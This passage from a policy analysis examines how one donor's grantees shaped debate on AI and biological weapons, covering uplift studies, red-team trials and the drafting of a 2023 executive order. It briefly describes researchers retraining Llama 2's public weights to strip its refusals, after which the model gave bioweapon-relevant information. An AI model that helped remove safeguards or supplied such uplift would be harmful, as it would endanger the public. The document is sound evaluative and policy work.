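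The working group does not publish its members' names, and participants are not allowed to reveal who said what. These rules probably make it easier for companies and Chinese organizations to take part. Because the names are unpublished, outsiders cannot count how many members work for Coefficient Giving's grantees, which they can do with the 2023 lists.

### A statement that many people could sign

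More than 35 experts signed NTI's public *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* through the forum in 2025, and the number later grew to 43. They warned that AI could lower barriers for attackers, "raise the ceiling" on the harm they can do, and weaken defenses such as DNA screening. They thought attackers might be able to use AI to design unusually dangerous pathogens within a few years, though they called the timing uncertain.

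At least six signatories worked for organizations with known Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving funding: two at NTI and one each at Johns Hopkins, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Blueprint Biosecurity and the Center for AI Safety. Claire Qureshi of the donor Sentinel Bio also signed. The rest included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, three scientists at Chinese institutions, and several people from Nigeria and India. Funding from one American donor is a poor explanation for why all these people agreed.

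The signatories agreed on rather little. They asked for "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", which does not commit them to any particular law. NTI made more specific requests separately, in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for safeguards, science funders to reward responsible development, and governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. The signatories did not sign that list. They signed the joint statement as individuals, so an Anthropic employee's signature does not show that Anthropic agreed.

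### Donors at the table

Open Philanthropy took part directly in the Bio Funders Forum, which NTI and CEPI held for funders of life science research, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Kavli Foundation. The organizers wanted funders to join the Bio Funders Compact, a public promise to consider biosecurity when making grants. Sentinel Bio was a founding signatory, but NTI did not list Open Philanthropy as one.

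AI design tools were one of several technologies on the agenda. Participants discussed requiring grant recipients to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. If enough funders did this, screening would spread without a law. NTI was asking its own donor to change how it made grants.

The Future of Life Institute was more directly involved in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) meetings, as a partner in the whole project. The two organizations invited academics, companies and officials to a roundtable on AI and biology in June 2025. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) sets out the findings and policy options. FAS's *Converging Risks* then drew on meetings about biology, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and other subjects.

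The project ended with a gala at the International Spy Museum on May 20, 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). More than 200 people attended, and FAS gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, among others. Blumenthal had earlier hosted a Horizon fellow. The Future of Life Institute helped run the meetings behind these reports, so it had a clearer opportunity to influence them than Open Philanthropy had through its general support for Johns Hopkins. FAS disclosed the partnership.

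### Where the recommendations agree

NTI and Johns Hopkins published the most detailed recommendations. RAND's position is harder to establish from these meetings. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an event that RAND and NTI held alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit, but it covers participants' discussions rather than RAND's recommendations. A dash in the table means no known recommendation from the meetings.

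| Policy | Johns Hopkins, 2023 | NTI, 2023 | RAND–NTI event, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Required before release, with independent evaluators and government spot checks | Before wide release; governments should encourage them with funding, regulation and other incentives | Participants discussed auditing |
| Screening of DNA orders | — (more research first on regulating biological service providers) | Required by law, with wider checks on customers | — |
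| Limits on access to tools or data | Government should study whether they would work | Controls on access to AI models now; research on limiting design tools, computing power and data | Participants discussed access controls and secure computing |
| Licensing of developers | — (but no release without evaluation) | — (experts had suggested it) | — |

CSET has no column because it produced none of these documents and had no representative on the published lists. Ben Buchanan attended the Johns Hopkins meeting, but as a White House official, after moving there from CSET. Evidently, not every organization that received a large grant from the same funder took part in these discussions.

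The organizations agreed most clearly on testing models before release, but Johns Hopkins wanted a legal ban on releasing untested models, while NTI put more weight on developers adopting tests and governments encouraging them. Johns Hopkins also wanted a liability law and new powers granted by Congress. NTI thought traditional regulation was too slow for AI and suggested that governments simplify their rule-making or give some authority to non-governmental bodies.

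The documents also differ in what they leave out. Johns Hopkins made no recommendation on DNA screening, which NTI wanted governments to require. Neither recommended licensing developers, although the ban on releasing untested models would work somewhat like a license for each new model. If the donor had supplied a common program, the documents would presumably be more alike.

### Shared names and wording

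Some people took part in more than one of these efforts. Nevo was interviewed for NTI's report, attended the Johns Hopkins meeting and joined NTI's forum. McKelvey is listed as a White House official in NTI's report and as a RAND employee at the Johns Hopkins meeting a month later. But James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA, was also interviewed by NTI, joined the forum and signed the statement. His expertise is enough to explain the invitations without a shared donor.

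Attendance lists are good evidence of who had the chance to exchange ideas, but they can't show who changed their mind, particularly when the host forbids attribution. They also leave out people who declined an invitation, just as lists of signatories leave out people who read the statement and refused to sign.

Carter and colleagues interviewed Sandbrink and adapted his chart of the distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm. The 2025 statement, which Sandbrink signed, contains both phrases. Open Philanthropy had funded his doctoral work. These links are fairly strong evidence that his idea spread through the field, but they do not show that the funding made anyone accept it. The 43 signatures are also endorsements of one text, which is weaker evidence about the risk than 43 separate assessments would be.

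Similar recommendations came from scientists writing on their own behalf. The Decoder reported on an open letter by 131 scientists who promised to keep evaluating their AI software for risks and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic of catastrophic risk from AI, was among them. Support for DNA screening is older than this network of donors. The US government recommended it to DNA companies in 2010, four years before Open Philanthropy took its name.

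## Who paid for the studies of AI and biological weapons, and what they found

Organizations that Open Philanthropy funded have published several of the most alarming studies of AI and biological weapons, and one of the most reassuring. Studies funded by governments, AI companies and other donors show a similar range. The results have depended on what the researchers measured, and on whether they compared people using AI with people who had only the internet, more than on who paid.

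The grantees' early work is still open to criticism. In 2023, researchers connected to SecureBio published two demonstrations that had no comparison group using only the internet, and policy papers treated one of them as stronger evidence than it was.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, co-wrote both papers. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* describes the MIT classroom exercise, in which three groups of students questioned chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots named possible pathogens and explained in general terms how people obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group that used only the web, and the paper does not discuss how much of the information was already easy to find. Two of the paper's authors worked at SecureBio.

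The other paper concerned models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The researchers held a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but the retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information.

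This design compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. That is good evidence that people can remove the safeguards, but it can't show whether the retrained model was more useful than a web search. Participants also lost a lot of time to false answers, and when they got stuck, the researchers asked the model the missing question themselves to find out whether it could answer. A novice would not have known what to ask. The paper nevertheless ended by proposing that developers who release weights be made liable for catastrophic misuse.

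### The "Propaganda or Science" dispute

The essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), by a pseudonymous writer who opposed restrictions on open-source AI, attacked both papers and the way others used them. The writer checked every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI policy paper that argued some future models would be too dangerous to release openly.

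The writer wanted evidence that a model provides something people can't easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that lacking it is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If equipment, materials and practical skill accounted for nearly all the difficulty, restricting the model would achieve little.

By the writer's account, none of the citations established both. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their own judgments, and outsiders could not see the tests behind Anthropic's. Sandbrink had described the risks as largely speculative. The MIT exercise was the only experiment with novices. GovAI cited it twice, as evidence that models could materially assist weapons development and that they could reduce the expertise dangerous research requires. Sandbrink, the think tank Helena and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, cited it too. Several different references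 could therefore lead a reader to the same uncontrolled exercise.

The writer then listed Open Philanthropy's grants, which were about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million to Helena, $77,000 to Sandbrink, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to GovAI. The essay suggests that Open Philanthropy might have paid in good faith for experiments that turned out to be unable to answer the question, or that it might have got "what they paid for and what they wanted", meaning research just good enough to cite in a footnote. The writer allowed that the truth could be somewhere in between.

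The essay's criticism of the evidence was largely correct, as several people who disagreed with its tone acknowledged. Its argument about funding is weaker. The writer started from one grantee's paper, so it is not surprising that many of that paper's sources came from the same circle. Although the essay was about missing control groups, the writer did not check a similar set of papers with other funders for comparison. The writer also found the material from AI companies unconvincing, which suggests that weak public evidence was common in the field.

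GovAI had also said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. The writer conceded that the essay should have distinguished more carefully between present and future models, but thought GovAI had switched between the two, describing the dangers of future models while asking for action soon.

a_g, a co-author of the Llama 2 paper who posted under that name, conceded a good deal. A comparison with Google would have made the study considerably more rigorous, and the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. a_g agreed that the results did not show a significant increase in risk from current open models, and wrote that the paper "doesn't really answer the question" of how those models compared with internet search.

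They also disagreed about the retrained model. The team had trained it further on virology papers, and critics objected that this merely put public information into a chatbot. The team then revised the paper to say that the extra training had not noticeably helped. The essay's writer complained that the revision reported no experiment to support this, while a_g maintained that the team had been able to assess the training's effect.

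a_g did not concede the main point. The paper's concern was future models, and a_g thought critics misunderstood why those would be useful. Unlike a library, a model can act as a cheap tutor that explains things and answers follow-up questions. a_g asked skeptics whether they would bet on language models having almost no effect on ordinary biology over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons research should be different. This is a good reply to the claim that public information makes the models harmless, but it is an argument about the future, and a_g admitted that the team could perhaps have made it without running the hackathon.

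Another SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, but acknowledged that someone who misreads secret evidence is still wrong. The essay's writer replied that an organization seeking new laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding.

One commenter named a paper, funded by Open Philanthropy, that contradicted the essay's harsher explanation. It argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to AI would not reduce the risk effectively. The essay itself cited a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had found that developing a weapon was a far greater obstacle than acquiring the basic knowledge. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute. These cases refute the idea that research funded by Open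 Philanthropy always reached the same conclusion. But the essay's writer found no mention of the Oxford paper on the main AI safety forums, or even on the institute's website. Policy papers could lean toward alarm because their authors read and cited the alarming research more, even if the donor had funded both kinds.

### RAND's red-team study

RAND was already running the kind of comparison the critics wanted. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams of three researchers play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for one of four fictional groups, such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two chatbots.

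Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, which makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations scored 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

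Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. The chatbots produced some troubling text, but it generally matched what was already on the internet. However, the control group had only four teams, and the researchers thought that differences in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot, so only a large effect would have been noticeable. The researchers did not measure how far the models of summer 2023 were from being useful, and they advised monitoring later models.

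RAND then faced the opposite criticism to the one made against SecureBio. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND might have overstated its result by concluding, from a study that tested only planning, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

RAND said the study's funding came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and did not name the donors. Mouton and colleagues thanked Jeff Alstott for overseeing the portfolio that included the study, and Jason Matheny for emphasizing research on AI and biology. Open Philanthropy had made large gifts to RAND in both fields by then, so it may well have been one of those supporters. If so, it helped pay for the most prominent early evidence against the claim that chatbots were already dangerous.

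In January 2024, OpenAI published a similar study of its own, of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's study, which had a quite different sponsor, got roughly the same result, although RAND's teams had to work around refusals and OpenAI gave its participants a research version of the model with fewer safeguards.

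### Knowledge tests and a different answer from RAND

In 2025 much of the concern came from tests of what models know. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both Open Philanthropy grantees, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But the test can't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare how people perform with and without a model.

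RAND also published a much more alarming paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They also argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who had made an explosive through complex chemistry.

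Their method had the same weakness as the 2023 demonstrations. They questioned the models themselves instead of having novices do it, and they made no comparison with the internet. People who can recognize a correct answer are poor substitutes for novices who can't. The bomb-maker's example shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult techniques alone, but it concerns chemistry, and it also shows that such people managed before chatbots.

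RAND has therefore published one paper concluding that attack planning was beyond the models' ability and another concluding that the models were already capable. The later models were better, which may explain part of the difference, and differences in method would explain much of the rest. Brent and McKelvey first posted their paper in June 2025, and RAND's page for the final version, from December, lists no funder. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND did not result in a uniform position on this subject.

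### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the test with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials and very little instruction. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

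The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, so there was no sign of a benefit. The AI group usually did a little better on individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

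So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices a small benefit and were unlikely to give them a very large one.

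Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

Outside experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper end of Active Site's range was little more than half that uplift.

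Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, paid for the trial. They advised on the design but had no authority over it. Sentinel and the Forum each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which also authorized publication, so they had a say in whether the results appeared. That is a legitimate concern in principle, but the two donors probably had opposite interests, since AI companies benefit from reassuring results and Sentinel works to reduce the threat. The board approved the release of a result that gave little support to the view that AI increases the threat of biological weapons.

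People from Open Philanthropy's grantees were also involved. Staff at SecureBio, RAND and Johns Hopkins helped with the design and operations, and Sarah Carter, the lead author of NTI's 2023 report, sat on the advisory board. The researchers expected a sizable uplift, tested for it in a way that could prove them wrong, and published the results when it did. They also registered their main measure before the trial started, which made it harder to switch to another measure if they disliked the result.

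### Newer studies

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government facility, had a similar outcome in 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology task, some with OpenAI's o1 model and some with only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to show that the model was the reason.

SecureBio and RAND staff have since reviewed the Active Site transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The novices had therefore failed partly because of bad information and partly because they lacked hands-on skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is less reassuring today because newer models may have removed one of the obstacles, but it would take another trial with people in a laboratory to show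 whether novices would now succeed.

AI models already give novices a large uplift on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI with several SecureBio co-authors, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as an internet-only group and sometimes outperformed experts. The models did better still when they answered alone, so the novices' involvement seems to have lowered the models' performance. The tasks were all done on a computer, and the contrast with Active Site's results suggests that the remaining difficulty lies largely in laboratory work.

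Anthropic reported that in a 2026 test, its Claude Mythos Preview model helped biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Even so, the result may be more worrying than those for novices, because experts need less help to become dangerous. No comparable trial has tested experts doing laboratory work.

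Esvelt, whose 2023 papers had started much of the argument, later ran a small controlled study that asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) credits the Aphorism Foundation and the MIT Media Lab with funding the study, and states that neither had any role in its design or in the decision to publish. Esvelt thus published an alarming result from a SecureBio project and a null result with other funding. The added control group explains the difference in results better than the change of funder.

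RAND has also begun to examine whether chatbots make biological design tools easier to operate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that the agents could carry out initial operations with such tools, which could lower the expertise users need. The researchers recommended targeted tests of whether agents can also produce useful designs.

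### Government assessments

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, assessed design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report requested by the Department of Defense. The committee found that the tools of the time could help design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still have to make it in a laboratory. The committee reviewed evidence rather than running an experiment, and it focused on design tools, so the report does not directly test the findings of the studies of chatbots and novices. Its conclusions about design tools were close to what Sandbrink had written in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's support.

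Other official bodies have disagreed with one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, as of late 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in bioweapon risk from AI beyond that from existing sources of information. It cites RAND's red-team study and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, for the same point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel under Yoshua Bengio wrote for a group of governments, described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. It added that governments and companies keep key evidence confidential to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore have difficulty checking official warnings, as they did with SecureBio's private evidence.

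### Results by funder

The table covers the main experiments and demonstrations. It leaves out NTI's 2023 report, which relied on interviews. A dash means no known figure or policy use.

| Study | Funder or host | Design | People | Internet-only group | Result | How others used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, 2023 | Authors included SecureBio staff | Students question chatbots | Three groups | No | Chatbots gave relevant information | GovAI and others cited it as evidence of danger |
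| Llama 2 hackathon, 2023 | Authors included SecureBio staff | Participants question safeguarded and retrained models | — | No | Retrained model gave some people most key information | Authors proposed liability for developers |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Unnamed RAND donors, RAND income | Teams write attack plans | 45 | Yes | No significant difference | Cited as evidence of little added risk |
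| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | Experts and students do written tasks | 100 | Yes | Small gains, not significant | — |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | Models and experts answer questions | — | No | o3 beat 94% of experts | Cited as a reason for laboratory trials |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | RAND, no funder named | Authors question three models | Authors only | No | Guidance judged accurate | Authors called for better benchmarks |
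| Esvelt, 2025 | Aphorism Foundation, MIT Media Lab | Biologists assess an unfamiliar hazard | — | Yes | No significant difference | — |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | US government laboratory | Novices do laboratory work | 10 | Yes | No significant difference | — |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation, Frontier Model Forum | Novices do laboratory work | 153 | Yes | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed it |
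| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Scale AI, with SecureBio co-authors | Novices take written tests | — | Yes | Large gain | — |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Experts write plans | 33 | Yes | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | — |

The type of task predicts the results of these studies much better than the funder does. People using recent models do well on written work, but beginners in a laboratory have gained little. Groups with Open Philanthropy money produced both the alarming demonstrations and RAND's null result. Anthropic, which paid for its own work, found a clear gain for experts, while OpenAI had found nothing significant two years earlier.

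The grantees compare unfavorably on method. The three studies that claimed to show models helping would-be attackers, without comparing that help with what the internet already offers (the MIT exercise, the Llama 2 hackathon, and Brent and McKelvey's dialogues), all came from organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. The experiments in the table by other sponsors all had a comparison group. Three papers are not many, however, and RAND had used a control group as early as 2023. Anthropic had also warned Congress that year on the basis of tests it did not publish. Still, a policymaker who read only the uncontrolled studies would have had a more frightening picture than the evidence justified, mostly from this donor's grantees.

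The remaining difference is in emphasis. SecureBio's researchers treated weak results from current models as a warning about future ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues responded to Active Site's null result by pointing to better models. This is often reasonable because AI has improved very quickly. But it also makes the threat narrative hard to disprove, since even a negative result can be taken as a sign of danger later, just as a positive one is taken as a sign of danger now. Researchers could avoid this by stating in advance what result would make them less worried.

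These comparisons would be more informative if the other funders were more independent. Sentinel Bio shares people and grantees with Open Philanthropy, and the AI companies have their own reasons to prefer certain answers. The Los Alamos trial had neither problem but was very small. The laboratory study that the Hewlett Foundation is funding should be a better check, since Hewlett has not focused its giving on catastrophic risk.

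## How proposals from grantees reached Congress and the White House

The federal government began to act on the AI-bio threat narrative in 2023, before most of the controlled studies existed. Open Philanthropy's grantees took part, and the path from Jeff Alstott's proposals to a presidential order is unusually well documented. Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before moving to RAND, where he wrote a licensing plan, testified to the Senate and reportedly helped draft the order.

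### The licensing plan

On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He said he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he hoped to persuade Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott told the recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

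Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in the same month. Alstott had probably started writing the plan before the money arrived, since dozens of staffers had supposedly seen it by April 19. But RAND and Open Philanthropy may well have been discussing the gift for weeks by then, so the dates don't show whether the gift affected the plan or the reverse.

Politico did not identify the staffers or find that any of them had used the plan. A few months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for AI legislation, but by then the idea had several prominent supporters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had recommended it in the Washington Post and in testimony to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. Critics and supporters disagreed about whether licensing would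 mainly benefit the largest AI companies. Congress did not pass the framework, so any influence Alstott's plan may have had on it did not extend to law.

### The Senate hearing

Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on September 19, 2023. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he warned that existing AI models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected that, without safeguards, a "lone actor" would eventually be able to kill millions. He said these views were his own, not RAND's, but noted that they built on Matheny's earlier testimony.

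Alstott was more cautious when Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked him about the risk. He replied that researchers were still working out "what the size of that risk is today". He would not discuss interim results from RAND's red-team study, which was unfinished and would later find no significant benefit from chatbots. He had therefore told senators that the models could help attackers before RAND knew whether they helped more than the internet did. Both of his statements can be true, but a senator could easily have missed the distinction.

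Hassan's question also rested on weak evidence. She mentioned a researcher who had told senators the week before that his team got Meta's AI system to explain how to develop a biological weapon, for $800 and a few hours' work. She did not say how the explanation compared with what the team could have found online.

Dewey Murdick, executive director of CSET, another grantee, disagreed with Alstott at the same hearing. He thought the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low", according to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), and said that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott thought that information barriers had been the last obstacle to biological weapons, and that protecting technical information was therefore critical. Open Philanthropy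 provided nearly all of CSET's money and only a small share of RAND's, yet Murdick was less worried about chatbots than Alstott was. If the donor had been paying for alarm, it would have expected Murdick to be the more worried of the two.

Politico reported that Alstott's message "landed with its intended audience" and quoted Senator Mitt Romney, who said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The transcript makes it seem less likely that Alstott changed Romney's mind. Romney was reacting to all three witnesses, one of whom had talked about weaponized drones and forged videos as well as pathogens. In his opening statement, before any of them spoke, he had said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful.

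Romney was also much less impressed by the recommendations than by the warnings. He said he understood about half of them, and that this might be an overstatement. He doubted that senators could draft a bill with safeguards at each stage of AI development. He wanted to put one official or agency in charge and let it hire the experts. Six weeks later, President Biden acted without waiting for Congress.

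### RAND's part in the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. In December, a second Politico article reported that RAND had played a significant part in writing the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarized that article in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to his summary, a senior information scientist at RAND, evidently Alstott, and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers safety and security and contains the main biological provisions. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

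A RAND spokesperson gave another account in September 2025, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked. These accounts are compatible, because researchers could have written long drafts at officials' request without Matheny's involvement, and RAND could fairly call such drafts recommendations. The accounts do not show how much of RAND's wording survived in the final order.

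Most of Cruz's letter concerned censorship. He believed the order would let officials decide what AI systems could tell Americans, and he cited RAND's earlier research on disinformation as a reason for suspicion. He also claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The table compares those recommendations with Section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

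| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match | Biological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners must report clusters; Commerce Department must propose rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | Partial | No |
| Developers must protect powerful models from theft | Developers must report what protection they use | Partial | No |
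| Independent assessors must review powerful models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests | Weak | Partly |
| A safe harbor lets companies and government share safety problems | No such provision | None | No |
| Sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines must check their customers | A federal framework includes customer screening; agencies must make its use a condition of research funding | Partial | Yes |
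| Suppliers must screen synthesized DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences but sets no length | Partial | Yes |

Cruz was right that the order and the testimony cover many of the same subjects. Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in Section 4, but none appears there in full. Alstott mostly wanted the government to require precautions, whereas Biden mostly required companies to report what they were doing. The biggest difference concerns the independent assessments, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. If the government could hold back a model after a bad assessment, it would have something close to the licensing power in Alstott's April plan, which Biden did not claim. Biden based the reporting rules on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which may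 be why he required companies to report information rather than get permission.

The closest match is the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Alstott suggested protecting models trained with more than that, which he described as several times more than any earlier system, and Biden's order used the same figure as its interim threshold for reporting. RAND could have supplied the figure, or both could have taken it from discussions among the same small group of experts. The thresholds for computing clusters are further apart. Alstott's example was a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order's interim threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 leading chips of the time at about 10^15 operations per second each.

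The direction of influence is also uncertain. White House staff were presumably well into drafting by the September hearing. If Alstott was helping them, the testimony and the order may resemble each other because he worked on both. He may also have been repeating ideas that he had picked up in the White House or that officials there already favored. And the order covers so many subjects, including visas and labels for AI-generated images, that almost any expert's recommendations would overlap with it somewhere.

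### The biological provisions

RAND cannot have originated the two recommendations on DNA and could at most have helped get them into the new order on AI. According to CSET's explanation of the order, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, had been urging mandatory screening of sequences and customers for decades. The government had issued voluntary screening guidelines in 2010, and most commercial suppliers already belonged to an industry consortium whose members commit to screening.

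In the order, Biden justified the screening rules partly by saying that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of people misusing synthetic DNA. He told the White House science office to design a screening framework within 180 days and gave the agencies that fund life sciences another 180 days to make it a condition of their grants. The framework was supposed to "encourage" suppliers to screen, so a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore it.

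Other parts of Section 4 drew on the threat narrative but did not closely follow any of Alstott's six recommendations. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests of whether their models lowered "the barrier to entry" for biological weapons. The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. These provisions correspond to the two dangers, from chatbots and from design tools, that Sandbrink had distinguished earlier that year.

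Biden also asked for more evidence. He ordered the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make weapons, especially biological ones, and had the Defense Department commission the National Academies' study of design tools. The decision to involve an independent scientific body suggests that the administration was not merely seeking support for a conclusion it had already reached.

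### Requested help and funded advocacy

Government officials often ask outside experts for help with technical text, but the officials decide what it is for and can rewrite or discard it. Advocacy starts with an outsider who wants a particular policy and looks for someone in government to adopt it. Alstott's April plan looks like advocacy because he circulated it himself, although some of the 40 staffers may have asked to see it. RAND says officials requested its help with the order.

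The distinction is less useful when a donor pays for the expert. Suppose a White House official asks RAND to draft a paragraph on DNA screening, and the person who drafts it works on a program supported by an Open Philanthropy gift. The official requested the paragraph, but the donor helped ensure that someone with an interest in the subject was available to write it. RAND and its critics could agree on these facts but disagree about whether the arrangement was proper.

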